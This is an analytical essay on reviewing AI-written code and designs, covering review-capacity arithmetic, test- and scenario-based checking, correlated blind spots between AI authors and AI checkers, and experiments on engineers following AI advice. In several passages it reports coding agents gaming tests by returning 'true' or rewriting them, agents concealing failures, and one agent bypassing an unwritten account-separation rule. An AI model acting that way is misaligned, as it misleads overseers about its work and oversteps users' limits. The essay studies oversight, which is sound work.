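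A model might also learn which failures people tend to notice, and confine its faults to places they rarely check. This feedback is the most speculative part of the argument. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer flattering models and that agents sometimes conceal their failures, but they don't cite a model that became harder to check because tired reviewers approved its work.

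### How many flaws get through

A small model shows how these effects combine. Suppose people review a share *r* of the work, and someone who reviews a flawed piece has a chance *c* of catching the flaw. The share of flaws that escape is then

1 − (*r* × *c*).

The numbers below are hypothetical.

| Situation | Flaws | Share reviewed | Chance of catching a flaw | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
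| Original output | 100 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 54 | 46 |
| Twice the output, equally good review | 200 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 108 | 92 |
| Twice the output, weaker review | 200 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 56 | 144 |

Doubling the output doubles the flaws that reviewers miss from 46 to 92, and weaker review adds another 52. Yet reviewers catch 56 flaws, slightly more than the original 54. A manager who counts only caught flaws would see no sign of trouble. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) makes the general point that institutions respond to the errors they detect, while undetected errors rise with volume.

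It might seem that a team could protect either *r* or *c* by letting the other one fall. Naito expresses the limit as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of items, *L* is the time that a proper review of one item takes, and *C* is the reviewers' total time. Once the left side exceeds the right, people have to skip some items or review them less thoroughly, and nothing stops them from doing both.

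For example, suppose a team has 100 hours a month for review and receives 100 code changes. It reviews 90 of them, spending about 67 minutes on each. Then agents raise the number of changes to 200, and the team reviews 140. It is reviewing more changes than before, but its coverage has fallen from 90% to 70% and each change gets only 43 minutes. If the chance of catching a flaw is proportional to the time spent, it falls from 0.6 to roughly 0.4, as in the table. Under that assumption, 100 hours of review catch about the same number of flaws however the team divides the time, so the team misses nearly all the additional flaws.

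The number of flaws a reviewer catches is probably not proportional to the time spent on each change. If most flaws are obvious within five minutes, reading everything quickly is the better choice. If a reviewer needs half an hour to understand a change, quick reading will catch hardly any flaws, and the team should review fewer changes, but thoroughly. People who think that approval requires understanding are in effect assuming that many of the serious flaws can be found only by a reviewer who has taken the time to understand the change.

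Both numbers can also fall for reasons other than lack of time. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), if a team gives every agent action the same depth of review, then as output grows, reviewers may skim, queues may stall, or the team may weaken its gate. Skimming lowers *c*, and weakening the gate lowers *r*. Fading skill lowers *c* even if reviewers have as much time as before. And after a long run of good results, people may reasonably feel they can check fewer changes, and check them less carefully.

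Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while. Naito calculates that if the review load grows 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays the overload by only 2.6 years. That result is theoretical, and Naito had in mind patent offices, courts and journals, which can't control how much other people send them. A company can reduce its review load by running fewer agents, though Branwen would have doubted that it would do so if its competitors didn't.

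The formula assumes that all flaws are equally serious and evenly spread, and that someone fixes every flaw a reviewer catches. A team that sends its riskiest changes to its best reviewers will do better than the formula suggests. AI systems may also make fewer mistakes. In the last row of the table, escapes would return to 46 if flaws per change fell by about two-thirds. A fall of that size seems possible for routine work, given how quickly models have been improving.

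### Adaptation, better tools and better-behaved models

Mitchell and colleagues discuss several reasons why their conclusion might be too pessimistic. One is that people may adapt to AI agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that someone has to follow and authorise. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust.

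Supervising does differ from searching, but the evidence that people are failing to adapt is thin. It includes blog posts, an anonymous Reddit post, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The weaker connectivity may only mean that the model did some of the writing. When an AI proposes a bracket or a bridge, the engineer gets a document to evaluate, which is closer to a search result than to a live agent.

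Mitchell and colleagues think clearer explanations and better logs can help reviewers, and they propose some tools of this kind. But they argue that a person needs attention and skill to use an explanation, so explanations don't solve the problem if the person is losing that attention and skill. An explanation can also be wrong, or make people trust a bad answer more. Better displays don't relieve the tiredness that comes from approving things all day, so Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to change working practices.

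The most ambitious objection is that AI systems will become so well aligned with what people want that nobody will need to supervise them closely. Mitchell and colleagues answer that no one has shown this will happen, and that laws and safety rules require oversight now. They also expect some failures from any system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs. In their view, training on human preferences isn't a reliable fix, because people often prefer fluent, agreeable answers that make them less sceptical.

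They add that companies increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which weakens human feedback as a way to correct the models. That is a fair concern, but it weakens their argument about the feedback loop, because a tired reviewer's approvals can do less damage in training when the company relies less on human approvals there.

### What carries over to design

A control room operator watches for a rare fault in a process that keeps moving, and may have seconds to respond. A design doesn't change while someone reads it. Bainbridge herself concluded that "humans working without time-pressure can be impressive problem solvers". Her findings on vigilance and sudden takeover therefore apply well to someone who supervises a running agent, but less well to an engineer who can spend days studying a drawing.

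Her point about practice applies much more directly. Engineers learn to recognise a bad design largely by making designs and seeing what goes wrong. Reviewing can also teach them, especially if they see how the finished design performs, but someone who only approves proposals may never develop the judgement that today's reviewers bring from earlier work. A queue of 200 proposals is also enough to put a design team under severe time pressure, even when no physical process forces it to hurry.

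Another gap in the research that Mitchell and colleagues draw on is that much of it concerns people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people whose job was to check the result. It is therefore better evidence that using AI can weaken skills than that overseeing AI can. The radiation study is more relevant to oversight because its clinicians were reviewing proposals.

The interviews with developers also come closer, though 12 of the 17 worked for the same company and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. They also contain evidence against a steady decline in attention. Many developers planned the work with the agent before it wrote any code, sometimes writing the crucial part themselves, and broke large jobs into pieces they could test separately. One read and approved every line, explaining that colleagues made decisions that depended on knowing exactly how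 the code worked. People who work like this may understand the design reasonably well even if they didn't produce most of it.

How much understanding a person needs also depends on what they have to decide. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets conditions close to those for meaningful human control, but they require usable evidence rather than an understanding of every internal computation. The hackathon builders, for example, did not need to understand ChatGPT's reasoning to see that the motorised trigger was unnecessary.

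The view that approval without understanding is not control is too strong if "understanding" means being able to reconstruct the design. It is more plausible if "understanding" means knowing what the design is for, what would count as failure, how bad a failure would be, and which parts are beyond the reviewer's knowledge. A reviewer who knows these things can refuse a design for a good reason or ask for a test, rather than guessing which designs to refuse or refusing them all.

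Even this lower standard is demanding, because one visible fault is enough to justify refusing a design, but approving it safely requires some confidence that no serious fault remains. Another developer in the interviews suggested putting all the human effort into the tests. People would take full responsibility for them and make sure they captured what the software was supposed to do. If the code passed, nobody would need to read it.

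## The view that tests, proofs and other AI systems should do the checking

Some software teams already work much as that developer suggested. StrongDM, a security software company, started one in July 2025 with a charter that told people to keep their hands off the code. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, the company's co-founder Justin McCarthy (2026) says the team has two rules, that people must not write code and that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Agents write the code from written specifications and keep working until the software passes its checks.

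People who favour this approach can agree that tired reviewers approve things they don't understand. They conclude that reviewers should judge a design by evidence of how it behaves instead of trying to read everything.

### Scenarios instead of reading

StrongDM's team made little progress until it added tests, and the agents soon began passing those without doing the intended work. An agent that only has to pass a narrow test can write a function that returns "true" whatever the input. If the test is stored with the code, the agent can also rewrite the test. So the team began writing what McCarthy calls scenarios, which follow a user from start to finish, and often kept them outside the code. He compares them to the data that AI developers hold back from training so they can test a model on examples it hasn't seen.

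A scenario might have a new employee ask for access to a database, get a manager's approval and lose the access on Friday. The team runs the software through its scenarios many times and estimates the share of runs that would satisfy the user, called the "satisfaction" score. A language model often judges whether a run would satisfy the user. The team also built working imitations of the services its software depends on, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs. These let it run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

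StrongDM still reserves human effort for stating what the software should do and correcting the system as a whole. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues more generally that when supervision falls, checking shifts to before and after the agent's work, because someone has to set the limits of its authority and then validate the result.

McCarthy doesn't report how many faults reached users, so his account shows that a team can work this way but not how safe the practice is. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the rule upends how people assign responsibility for software, and that regulators aren't prepared for it.

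### Management by exception

Boris Cherny's "Steps of AI Adoption", posted on 17 July 2026, lead gradually to a similar result. Rentier Digital's *What Is Your AI Maturity Level?* summarises them. At step 0, nobody uses AI for anything important. At step 1, a person works alongside one agent, and at step 2 they run five to ten at once. At step 3, agents review each other's work, routine changes merge automatically, and people handle the exceptions. At step 4, one person directs a thousand or more agents and reviews outcomes instead of code.

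In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Addy Osmani calls a similar arrangement "management by exception". It relies heavily on the alarms, because people probably won't see a fault that doesn't set one off.

Six months earlier, Cherny's advice gave people a larger role in checking the code. InfoQ (2026) reported in January that he recommended giving Claude a way to verify its own work, such as a test suite or a browser, which he said could make the result two to three times better. Engineers on his team still read pull requests, but the code was already in good shape by then. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* describes a similar division of labour, in which Claude handles style, bugs and tests while people review code that calls for their expertise.

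Anthropic also has a commercial interest here, because it sells coding agents. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* argues that unchanged reviews and approval gates are stalling the gains from such agents. Engineered Intelligence's *The Greenfield Privilege* complains that calls to abolish code review come from vendors selling the replacement and from new projects "where nobody is teaching anybody anything".

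Part of the idea also has support beyond vendors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action in a long chain. It recommends having people decide at set points, chosen based on how risky and reversible each action is, and relaxing the approval requirements for agents that prove reliable.

### Why behaviour can be better evidence

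People can find out what a design does by running it, at least for the cases they try, as the hackathon builders did with their spring and the scientists did with GPT-5's centrifuge step. A reviewer who only reads the design has to predict what it will do. Aviation rules already allow some software tools to replace human checks, provided someone qualifies the tools first.

Automated checks also stay equally thorough when repeated. A team can run the same thousand checks after every small correction, when a tired person would be tempted to skim. Anyone who doubts the result can run the checks again, whereas a reviewer's approval leaves little to re-examine.

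Besides running tests that people wrote, AI systems can find flaws themselves. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Mohamed Chahine Ghanem, 2026) cites the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, in which the US defence research agency DARPA banned human help. Of the 63 flaws that the organisers planted, the competing systems found 54 and produced accepted patches for 68%. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source software. The average cost was about $152 per task.

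The best case for this view comes from mathematics. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The human proof runs to thousands of pages across hundreds of journal articles. Suppose AI agents rewrote all of it in a form that a proof checker could verify.

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms or earlier results by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on whether a careful mathematician or a confused AI agent wrote the steps. People have to trust the checker, but they can examine it once and use it for many proofs. They also have to read the theorem's statement and definitions. For the classification, that would take some work, but far less than reading the whole proof.

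Someone does have to read the theorem's statement. If the agents accidentally defined "finite simple group" so that no group met the definition, the claim that every such group is on the list would be trivially true, and the checker would accept it. But a mathematician who has checked the definitions knows exactly what the theorem claims without following the proof. People approving work they could not have done themselves probably can't do better than this.

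Engineers can also prove that software meets its specification. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, did this for their code. As Ghanem notes, the proof depends on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the code that starts the system. Physical designs depend on even more such assumptions, about materials, loads and how people will use what is built.

### A check covers only what someone specified

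In the footbridge example, the first specification left out wheelchair access. A proof that the bridge met that specification would have been valid even though wheelchair users could not have crossed. Most software specifications are less complete than the footbridge's, and most tests cover only part of the specification.

METR (2026) measured how much the tests in one well-known benchmark miss. The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, gives AI agents real problems from open-source projects and runs each project's tests on their solutions. METR asked maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, whether they would accept the agents' solutions. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests.

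Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, The Decoder reported. METR also included human-written patches known to be good, according to LeadDev, and the result holds after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The maintainers rejected many of the AI-written changes because they passed the tests without fixing the underlying problem, rather than for their style, The Decoder found.

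The agents in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and today's would presumably do better. They also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would, so METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit. OpenAI points out that tests taken from pull requests can also be too strict. People wrote them to validate one particular change, so a different solution that works may fail them. METR's result is therefore strong evidence against treating a passed test suite as approval, but weaker evidence against StrongDM's scenarios, which start from what a user wants.

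Scenarios still depend on someone thinking of the requirement. Rentier Digital describes a person who manages several websites and must keep their accounts strictly separate, but never wrote the rule down because it seemed too obvious. An agent finished a task more efficiently by going through a different account, and that one change ended months of separation. The writer thinks any code reviewer would have approved the change too, which seems right for a reviewer who didn't know the rule. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that human code review catches a missing requirement only if the reviewer already knows the requirement.

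AI systems can look for gaps in specifications as well as in code. In *Miscellaneous Thoughts About Building Stuff with AI in July 2026*, Brent Ozar (2026) describes using one vendor's model to write code and another's to review it. On one difficult problem, the reviewing model found serious bugs ten rounds in a row before he discarded the code and started again. When reviews keep finding serious bugs, he now recommends having the reviewing model examine the original design specification.

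### When the checker shares the author's blind spots

People who use a second model to check the first assume that it will catch what the first one missed. Ghanem doubts this assumption is safe when the models learned from similar data. A model that tends to write a certain kind of flaw probably classifies code with that flaw as normal, so a similar model may not flag it.

His way of measuring the problem builds on work by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee from 1985. Let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the author makes a certain kind of error on task *x*, and *t*(*x*) the chance that the checker misses it. The share of tasks on which a flaw escapes both is the average of *b* × *t*, which equals

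(average of *b*) × (average of *t*) + covariance of *b* and *t*.

People who multiply the two error rates are assuming that the covariance is zero. It is positive if the checker tends to fail on the same tasks as the author. Ghanem's "coincident-failure ratio" divides the actual escape rate by the rate that multiplication predicts. A ratio of 1 means the errors are independent, and a higher ratio means the author and the checker tend to fail together.

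A team can estimate the ratio by planting flaws from other sources. If an AI reviewer misses 20% of the planted flaws and 60% of the flaws the author model introduced, the ratio of the miss rates is 3.

The same arithmetic works for two checkers. Suppose each misses 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss

0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12,

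or 12%. That is three times as many escapes, although each checker is as good as before. (The ratio here is 3 and the correlation is 0.5, because they measure the overlap differently.)

A shared blind spot can produce exactly these numbers. For example, suppose that 100 of 900 flaws are invisible to both checkers, and that each checker independently misses a tenth of the other 800. Each would then miss 180 flaws, or 20%, and both would miss the 100 invisible flaws plus 8 others, or 12%. The table shows what happens when the team adds more checkers of the same kind.

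| Number of checkers | Flaws that escape if misses are independent | Flaws that escape with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 180 |
| 2 | 36 | 108 |
| 3 | 7 | 101 |
| 4 | 1 | 100 |

A second checker is well worth having whether or not it shares a blind spot with the first. If it does, further similar checkers add almost nothing, and a team that assumes the checkers err independently will think it has nearly eliminated flaws when a ninth of them remain.

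Ghanem ran no experiment himself, but he collects evidence that AI errors overlap. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents write 48 programs from one specification, using 23 models. The programs often failed on the same inputs, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Even so, taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Nogueira and colleagues found that a majority vote among five models gave less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. Both experiments compared models that were all acting as authors. Nobody has yet measured how much errors overlap between models that write, review and test the same software, the arrangement Ghanem worries about most.

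Buying the second model from another company helps less than it might seem, because companies train on much of the same public material. Ghanem also cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models make more similar errors as they become more capable. If that continues, better AI reviewers will miss fewer flaws but be worse at catching the remaining ones in each other's work.

Tools that don't learn from data avoid most of this problem. A fuzzer, for example, runs a program on huge numbers of odd inputs and checks for crashes, so it doesn't rely on a learned idea of what normal code looks like. But it can't find a leak of private data that doesn't cause a crash. StrongDM's method avoids only part of the problem. Its imitation services give real evidence of how the software behaves, but when a language model judges whether the user would be satisfied, it may misinterpret what the user wanted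 in the same way the coding agent did.

### GitHub's AI reviewer in practice

In February 2025, GitHub, the largest host of open-source software, introduced Copilot Reviewer, an AI system that comments on pull requests. A human maintainer still decides whether to merge them. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, compared 689 maintainers who began using it with 1,902 who had not, across 3,937 projects.

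Pull requests from people merged slightly faster when Copilot reviewed them. At any given moment, an open pull request from a person was 4.2% more likely to merge if Copilot had reviewed it (a hazard ratio of 1.042). One from a bot was 21.5% less likely to merge with Copilot's review (a ratio of 0.785). Copilot's advantage also shrank as changes got larger.

Most of the bots behind the figure for bots were simple programs that follow fixed rules, and AI agents accounted for only 1.7% of all pull requests. Xu and colleagues also compared the bots' pull requests with all those that Copilot had not reviewed, most of which came from people, so the difference may arise because maintainers merge bots' work more slowly, with or without an AI reviewer.

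The AI reviewer made some reviews quicker, but it did not give maintainers less to do, and workload matters more for the idea that AI can take over checking. After adopting it, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and handled about 14% more comments on each. Human submissions rose at first and later fell below the comparison group's, while bots' submissions kept rising. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, where those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up.

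Neither study tests StrongDM's approach, because people still made the final decision in the GitHub projects, and neither measured how many flaws got through. Newman and colleagues mention another company where AI review has largely replaced human review.

### Human reviewers have blind spots too

Defenders of automated checking can reply that it should be compared with real human reviewers, who also miss flaws, and miss the same ones as each other because people with similar training make similar mistakes. In an experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had people independently write 27 versions of a program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

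Ghanem accepts this, but thinks a person probably shares fewer errors with an AI system than another AI system does. If so, even a mediocre human reviewer can be valuable. In the example above, two AI checkers leave 108 flaws undetected, and adding a third AI checker of the same kind reduces that only to 101. Adding a person who misses 40% of flaws, independently of the AI checkers, would reduce it to about 43.

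That advantage disappears easily. If the person reads the AI systems' reassuring reports first and therefore misses 90% of the flaws in the shared blind spot, about 93 flaws go undetected, which is hardly better than adding the third AI checker. Ghanem cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. This is only indirect evidence about reviewers, because the participants were writing code rather than reviewing it.

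Ghanem's own proposal lets machines act alone where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, attackers can't influence the inputs, and an independent check exists. A person would still approve each change to sensitive code, such as login code, and people would always decide changes to the specification. By these criteria, a workshop could leave much of the checking of a cheap prototype bracket to a test rig, since it can test many brackets until they break. A town can simulate a footbridge and load-test its parts, but it may not be able to test the whole bridge until it is built, so someone independent should examine the design before then.

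For those human approvals, Ghanem proposes that reviewers form their own judgement before they see the machine's. He predicts that if they see its verdict first, what they miss will overlap more with what the machine gets wrong, but he presents this as an untested hypothesis.

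## Do engineers defer to designs an AI proposes?

Ghanem's proposal matters most if engineers tend to accept a machine's verdict once they have seen it. Experiments in engineering design suggest that they do this only under some conditions. When participants could compare two designs for themselves, they often rejected good advice. They accepted advice more readily when the choice involved a difficult trade-off, or when the machine gave them a complete, well-written plan. Most participants were students, and much of the advice came from simulated or specialised systems, not chatbots.

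### Choosing between jet engine brackets

Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025), in *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice*, tested this directly by asking 90 people to choose between pairs of brackets that support a jet engine's weight during handling. The designs came from a public General Electric contest. Participants could rotate each bracket on screen, see how it deformed under load, and compare its weight and maximum displacement (how far it moved under the worst load) on a graph. The screen also showed which bracket an optimisation model recommended, and participants knew the model could be wrong.

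The researchers simulated the model. They ranked 381 bracket designs from a contest by Pareto optimality. The top rank held every design that no other design beat on one objective without doing worse on another. The researchers then removed those designs, repeated the test on the rest to get the second rank, and continued until every design had a rank. If two brackets were at least four ranks apart, the higher-ranked one counted as the right answer.

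Each person judged 30 pairs of brackets. In 21 pairs, one bracket was better, and the advice was correct for 15 of them (71%). In the other nine, both brackets had the same rank, though one might be lighter and the other stiffer, and the advice was arbitrary.

In August 2021, 33 people made the choice using weight and displacement. In November 2023, another 57 also considered how long each bracket would take to 3D print. Some of the second group also saw an extra design as an example of what the model would recommend. The table gives the median results.

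| | Two objectives | Three objectives | Three objectives and an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when one bracket was better | 57% | 62% | 62% |
| Chose the better bracket when the advice was right | 73% | 76% | 73% |
| Chose the better bracket when the advice was wrong | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Chose the better bracket overall | 76% | 76% | 75% |
| Followed the advice in near-ties | 78% | 45% | 44% |

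Someone who always chose the better bracket would have agreed with the advice 71% of the time. Participants agreed less often, so Nandy and colleagues concluded that they underused the advice. In the two-objective test, a typical participant ignored about four of the 15 good recommendations and followed one of the six bad ones.

I​gnoring good advice doesn't have to mean distrusting it, though. Suppose someone never looks at the advice and picks the better bracket 76% of the time. They will still agree with the advice by coincidence in

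0.76 × 0.71 + 0.24 × 0.29 ≈ 0.61,

or 61% of cases. That is close to what all three groups did, so people may simply have judged the brackets for themselves and paid little attention to the advice. The researchers didn't measure how well participants chose without advice, so the experiment can't show whether the advice helped.

Some of the apparent mistakes were also disagreements about priorities. The ranking weighted all objectives equally, but many participants put strength first because the bracket was for an aircraft. An engineer who rejects a lighter bracket because it is weaker is arguably reviewing the design well.

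In the near-ties with two objectives, by contrast, people followed the arbitrary advice 78% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They followed it most when the brackets differed greatly in both weight and displacement, which made the trade-off hard to judge. When the two brackets were nearly identical, they followed it closer to half the time. One of the most accurate participants reported using a rule of thumb for clear cases and sometimes following the model when the graph didn't show which design was better.

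Following the advice did no harm here, because neither bracket was worse by the experiment's ranking. The people who followed it most even tended to be more accurate on the other pairs. But how much weight to accept for a stiffer bracket depends on priorities, and people are supposed to make that kind of decision themselves when an AI only proposes. In this test, they often followed an arbitrary recommendation instead.

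The effect disappeared with three objectives. Many participants in that test said they considered the objectives in a particular order, and one used the third to decide when the first two were close. This may explain the change, but the two tests also involved different people and different brackets, and took place more than two years apart, with ChatGPT's release in between.

The example designs made no measurable difference. Of the 29 people who answered a question about the examples, 15 said the designs helped explain the advice and 14 said they didn't. These results apply only to showing a similar design, not to giving written reasons.

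### When a veto improves on the advice

Participants chose the better bracket slightly more often than the advice did, 76% of the time against 71%. Whether people improve on an adviser depends on how good the adviser is. Let *p* be the share of advice that is right, *c* the share of bad advice that people reject, and *f* the share of good advice that they reject. People do better than they would by always following the advice if

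(1 − *p*) × *c* > *p* × *f*.

In the two-objective test, *c* was 0.83 and *f* was 0.27. At those rates, people improve on the advice only if it is right less than about 75% of the time. If the advice were right 95% of the time and *c* and *f* stayed the same, people would choose the better bracket about 74% of the time, compared with 95% for someone who always followed the advice.

Outside an experiment, the two kinds of mistake rarely do equal harm. Rejecting a sound bracket may waste a day, but accepting one that breaks may destroy an engine. A reviewer can therefore be worth having even when the AI is right far more than 75% of the time. But as AI proposals improve, a reviewer who rejects a quarter of the good ones costs the employer more money, and the employer will be tempted to tell them to stop.

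People may also reject good designs because they look odd. In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) asked 156 students, 29 of them drone pilots or hobbyists, to pick the best of two, eight or 16 AI-generated drones for a given job, such as watching wildfires while carrying at least 10 kg of equipment. Participants chose most accurately when they saw only performance figures. Adding a picture made them less accurate, and they preferred drones with a conventional, symmetrical shape.

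"Best" here meant best in a simulation. An experienced engineer might notice something in a picture that the simulation leaves out, such as a part that would be hard to repair. But people ask an AI for designs partly to get unusual ones, and a reviewer who prefers familiar shapes will tend to reject them.

### Confidence and skill

Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan (2022), in *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?*, found little sign that more skilled engineers are better at resisting bad advice. They analysed an experiment in which 100 mechanical engineering students worked on trusses, frames of connected bars like those in many bridges. For each problem, students chose a change they thought would improve the truss's strength-to-weight ratio. They then saw an AI's suggestion, made a final choice and learned whether it had helped.

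For the first 20 problems, half the students had an AI that was right 80% of the time, and the other half had one that was right 20%. Students gained five points for a good choice and lost five for a bad one. They found the task hard, and their own first choices averaged about −35 on a scale from −100 to 100. A student who accepted every suggestion would have scored about 60 with the good AI and −60 with the poor one, so the best policy was to accept most of the good AI's suggestions and few of the poor one's.

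More skilled students did not accept suggestions from either AI significantly less often than less skilled students did. Students with less confidence in their own ability generally accepted more suggestions, but only from the poor AI. Among students working with the poor AI, confidence was also mostly unrelated to skill, so a capable student with low confidence could be quite likely to follow bad advice.

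In a related experiment with chess positions, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022, *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*) found that people's confidence in themselves, not in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestions. People often blamed themselves for a poor AI's mistakes, which could start a vicious cycle in which they kept relying on it.

The truss task didn't produce quite the same cycle. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* reports that students' confidence in the AI changed when it performed poorly but not when it performed well. Their confidence in themselves fell whenever the AI's accuracy changed, even when accuracy improved. Nandy and colleagues also describe an analysis of the truss task in which low self-confidence and high confidence in the AI were associated with accepting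 fewer suggestions, roughly the reverse of the chess result.

That seems to conflict with the finding that less confident students relied more on the poor AI. Both results may be true, because one is about individual decisions and the other compares students' overall reliance. Either way, a manager probably can't predict which engineers will follow bad advice by asking how confident they feel.

### Effects on the finished design

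Several experiments measured whether AI help led to better designs. *When faced with increasing complexity* (Song, Soria Zurita and colleagues, 2021) found the clearest benefit. The study compared 37 student designers who had AI help with 33 who worked alone, all at US universities. Everyone started with the same basic drone and had two 20-minute sessions to meet increasingly difficult targets for range, payload, cost and speed. The AI suggested drones from a large database of designs that another AI system had generated.

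Designers with AI help submitted more distinct drones, and their drones scored higher on quality at the first three levels of difficulty. They also spent more of their effort evaluating and managing designs, and less adjusting the sizes of parts. They could test any drone's performance immediately, so they didn't have to take the AI's suggestions on trust.

Song and colleagues concluded that AI helped most with moderately difficult targets, because the difference in quality was not statistically significant at the fourth level. But the estimated effect on quality was about as large at the fourth level (0.68 standard deviations) as at the third (0.66), which weakens that conclusion. The fourth-level difference may have missed significance because too few drones met such hard targets. No drones met the fifth and hardest set of targets.

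AI help can also make good designers worse. In *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams*, Zhang, Raina and colleagues (2021) gave some teams an AI assistant for a truss design task, then abruptly changed the problem partway through. The AI improved the early work of low-performing teams but hurt high-performing teams both before and after the change. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams* attributes the harm to mental overload and misplaced confidence, which created an "illusion of success". According to Nandy and colleagues, the research also indicated that teams often stopped exploring for themselves once they began following the AI's advice.

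This explanation is plausible because a strong team has more to lose by giving up its own search. The harm isn't inevitable, though. *Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams* reports a later, large experiment in which AI assistants with suitable interfaces helped teams coordinate, perform better and adapt to disruptions.

Those assistants were specialised design systems. *AI-assisted design synthesis and human creativity in engineering education*, by Tsakalerou, Akhmadi and colleagues (January 2026), describes a workshop that used ChatGPT instead. Small teams had 45 minutes to build a tabletop catapult that could throw a marble at least 50 centimetres, using craft sticks, rubber bands and a plastic spoon. Seven teams used ChatGPT and five did not. Unlike the two builders in the Norwegian hackathon, the ChatGPT teams were free to change or ignore its suggestions.

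All five teams without ChatGPT said their catapult worked well, but only two of the seven teams with ChatGPT did. Three of the teams without ChatGPT considered at least three designs. None of the ChatGPT teams did, even though their instructions included a prompt asking for three different concepts. The ChatGPT teams spent much of their time writing prompts, interpreting the answers and adapting them to the materials. The other teams started building straight away, which left more time for testing.

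This is weak evidence that ChatGPT made the catapults worse. With so few teams, the difference in how well they worked narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). The teams also rated their own catapults, although the researchers could have measured how far each marble went. The article gives the number of teams as eight in one place and 12 in another. The account of how teams spent their time is more useful, because it suggests that AI help can be harmful even when nobody trusts it too much. If people have only 45 minutes, reading suggestions takes time away from finding out what works.

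Hohnbaum, Schröder and colleagues (2026), in *More AI means less design?*, found a similar association in design education. Students who used AI more tended to apply design methods less well and develop poorer product concepts. Students who were already struggling may have turned to AI more often, so the result doesn't show whether AI use caused the poorer work.

### Complete plans from language models

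A bracket recommendation is a choice between two visible options, but a language model often gives people a single plan, and anything it leaves out is easy to miss. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) studied this in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, with members of the public who planned a work retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. The researchers had GPT-4 write advice for each event, then deleted one key step from it.

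In the first study, 200 people could ask for the advice or work without it. The instructions warned them that AI systems make mistakes and suggested checking important information. The most complete plan for each event would win $10. People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended not to notice that the key step was missing. In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. Seeing the advice made people more confident in both the AI and themselves.

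Random assignment makes the second result good evidence that advice raises confidence. The evidence on missing steps is less conclusive, because people who choose to ask for advice, or to rely on it heavily, may already be less careful. Planning a dinner party is also very different from designing a bracket, and a professional engineer would have checklists. Still, the combination of a longer plan, a hidden gap and greater confidence is worrying for design review. A missing drainage hole or wheelchair ramp is harder for a reviewer to catch than a wrong bolt size, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

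Software developers who review a coding agent's plan face another difficulty, because the plan describes work the agent has not done yet. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers, some of whom planned the work carefully with the agent and then reviewed the plan instead of the result. "I just look at the plan," one said, adding that they didn't care what the agent did in between. Another wanted instructions that a model could "blindly follow".

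Reviewing a plan carefully is sensible because a plan is easier to change than finished code, but it is a mistake to assume that the agent followed it. Other developers in the same study said that agents sometimes went off on a tangent, or made an important technical decision and then forgot it hours later. The interviews don't show how often that happened, or how often reviewing only the plan let a fault through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested ways of making people think harder about AI plans for writing tasks. It treats over-reliance as a risk with plans, as with any other AI output.

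How much the developers trusted agents depended on the task. One let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration, where poor design hardly mattered. Others closely checked agents' changes to large existing systems, and one of them was stricter with an agent's changes than with a colleague's. Developers tended to trust agents more on unfamiliar subjects. When working on such subjects, one gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer if the answers agreed, although two agents can easily make the same mistake.

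### Practising engineers

Few experiments have involved working engineers. Of the 90 people in the bracket experiments, 82 were students and only five said they were working professionals. The catapult workshop included lecturers and industry mentors, but it was too small to compare them with the other participants. *DUCTILE* (2026) tested an AI agent for engineering analysis in product development with two engineers. The paper says that their behaviour can't be taken as representative of engineers in general, and calls for a controlled comparison of a larger group working with and without the agent.

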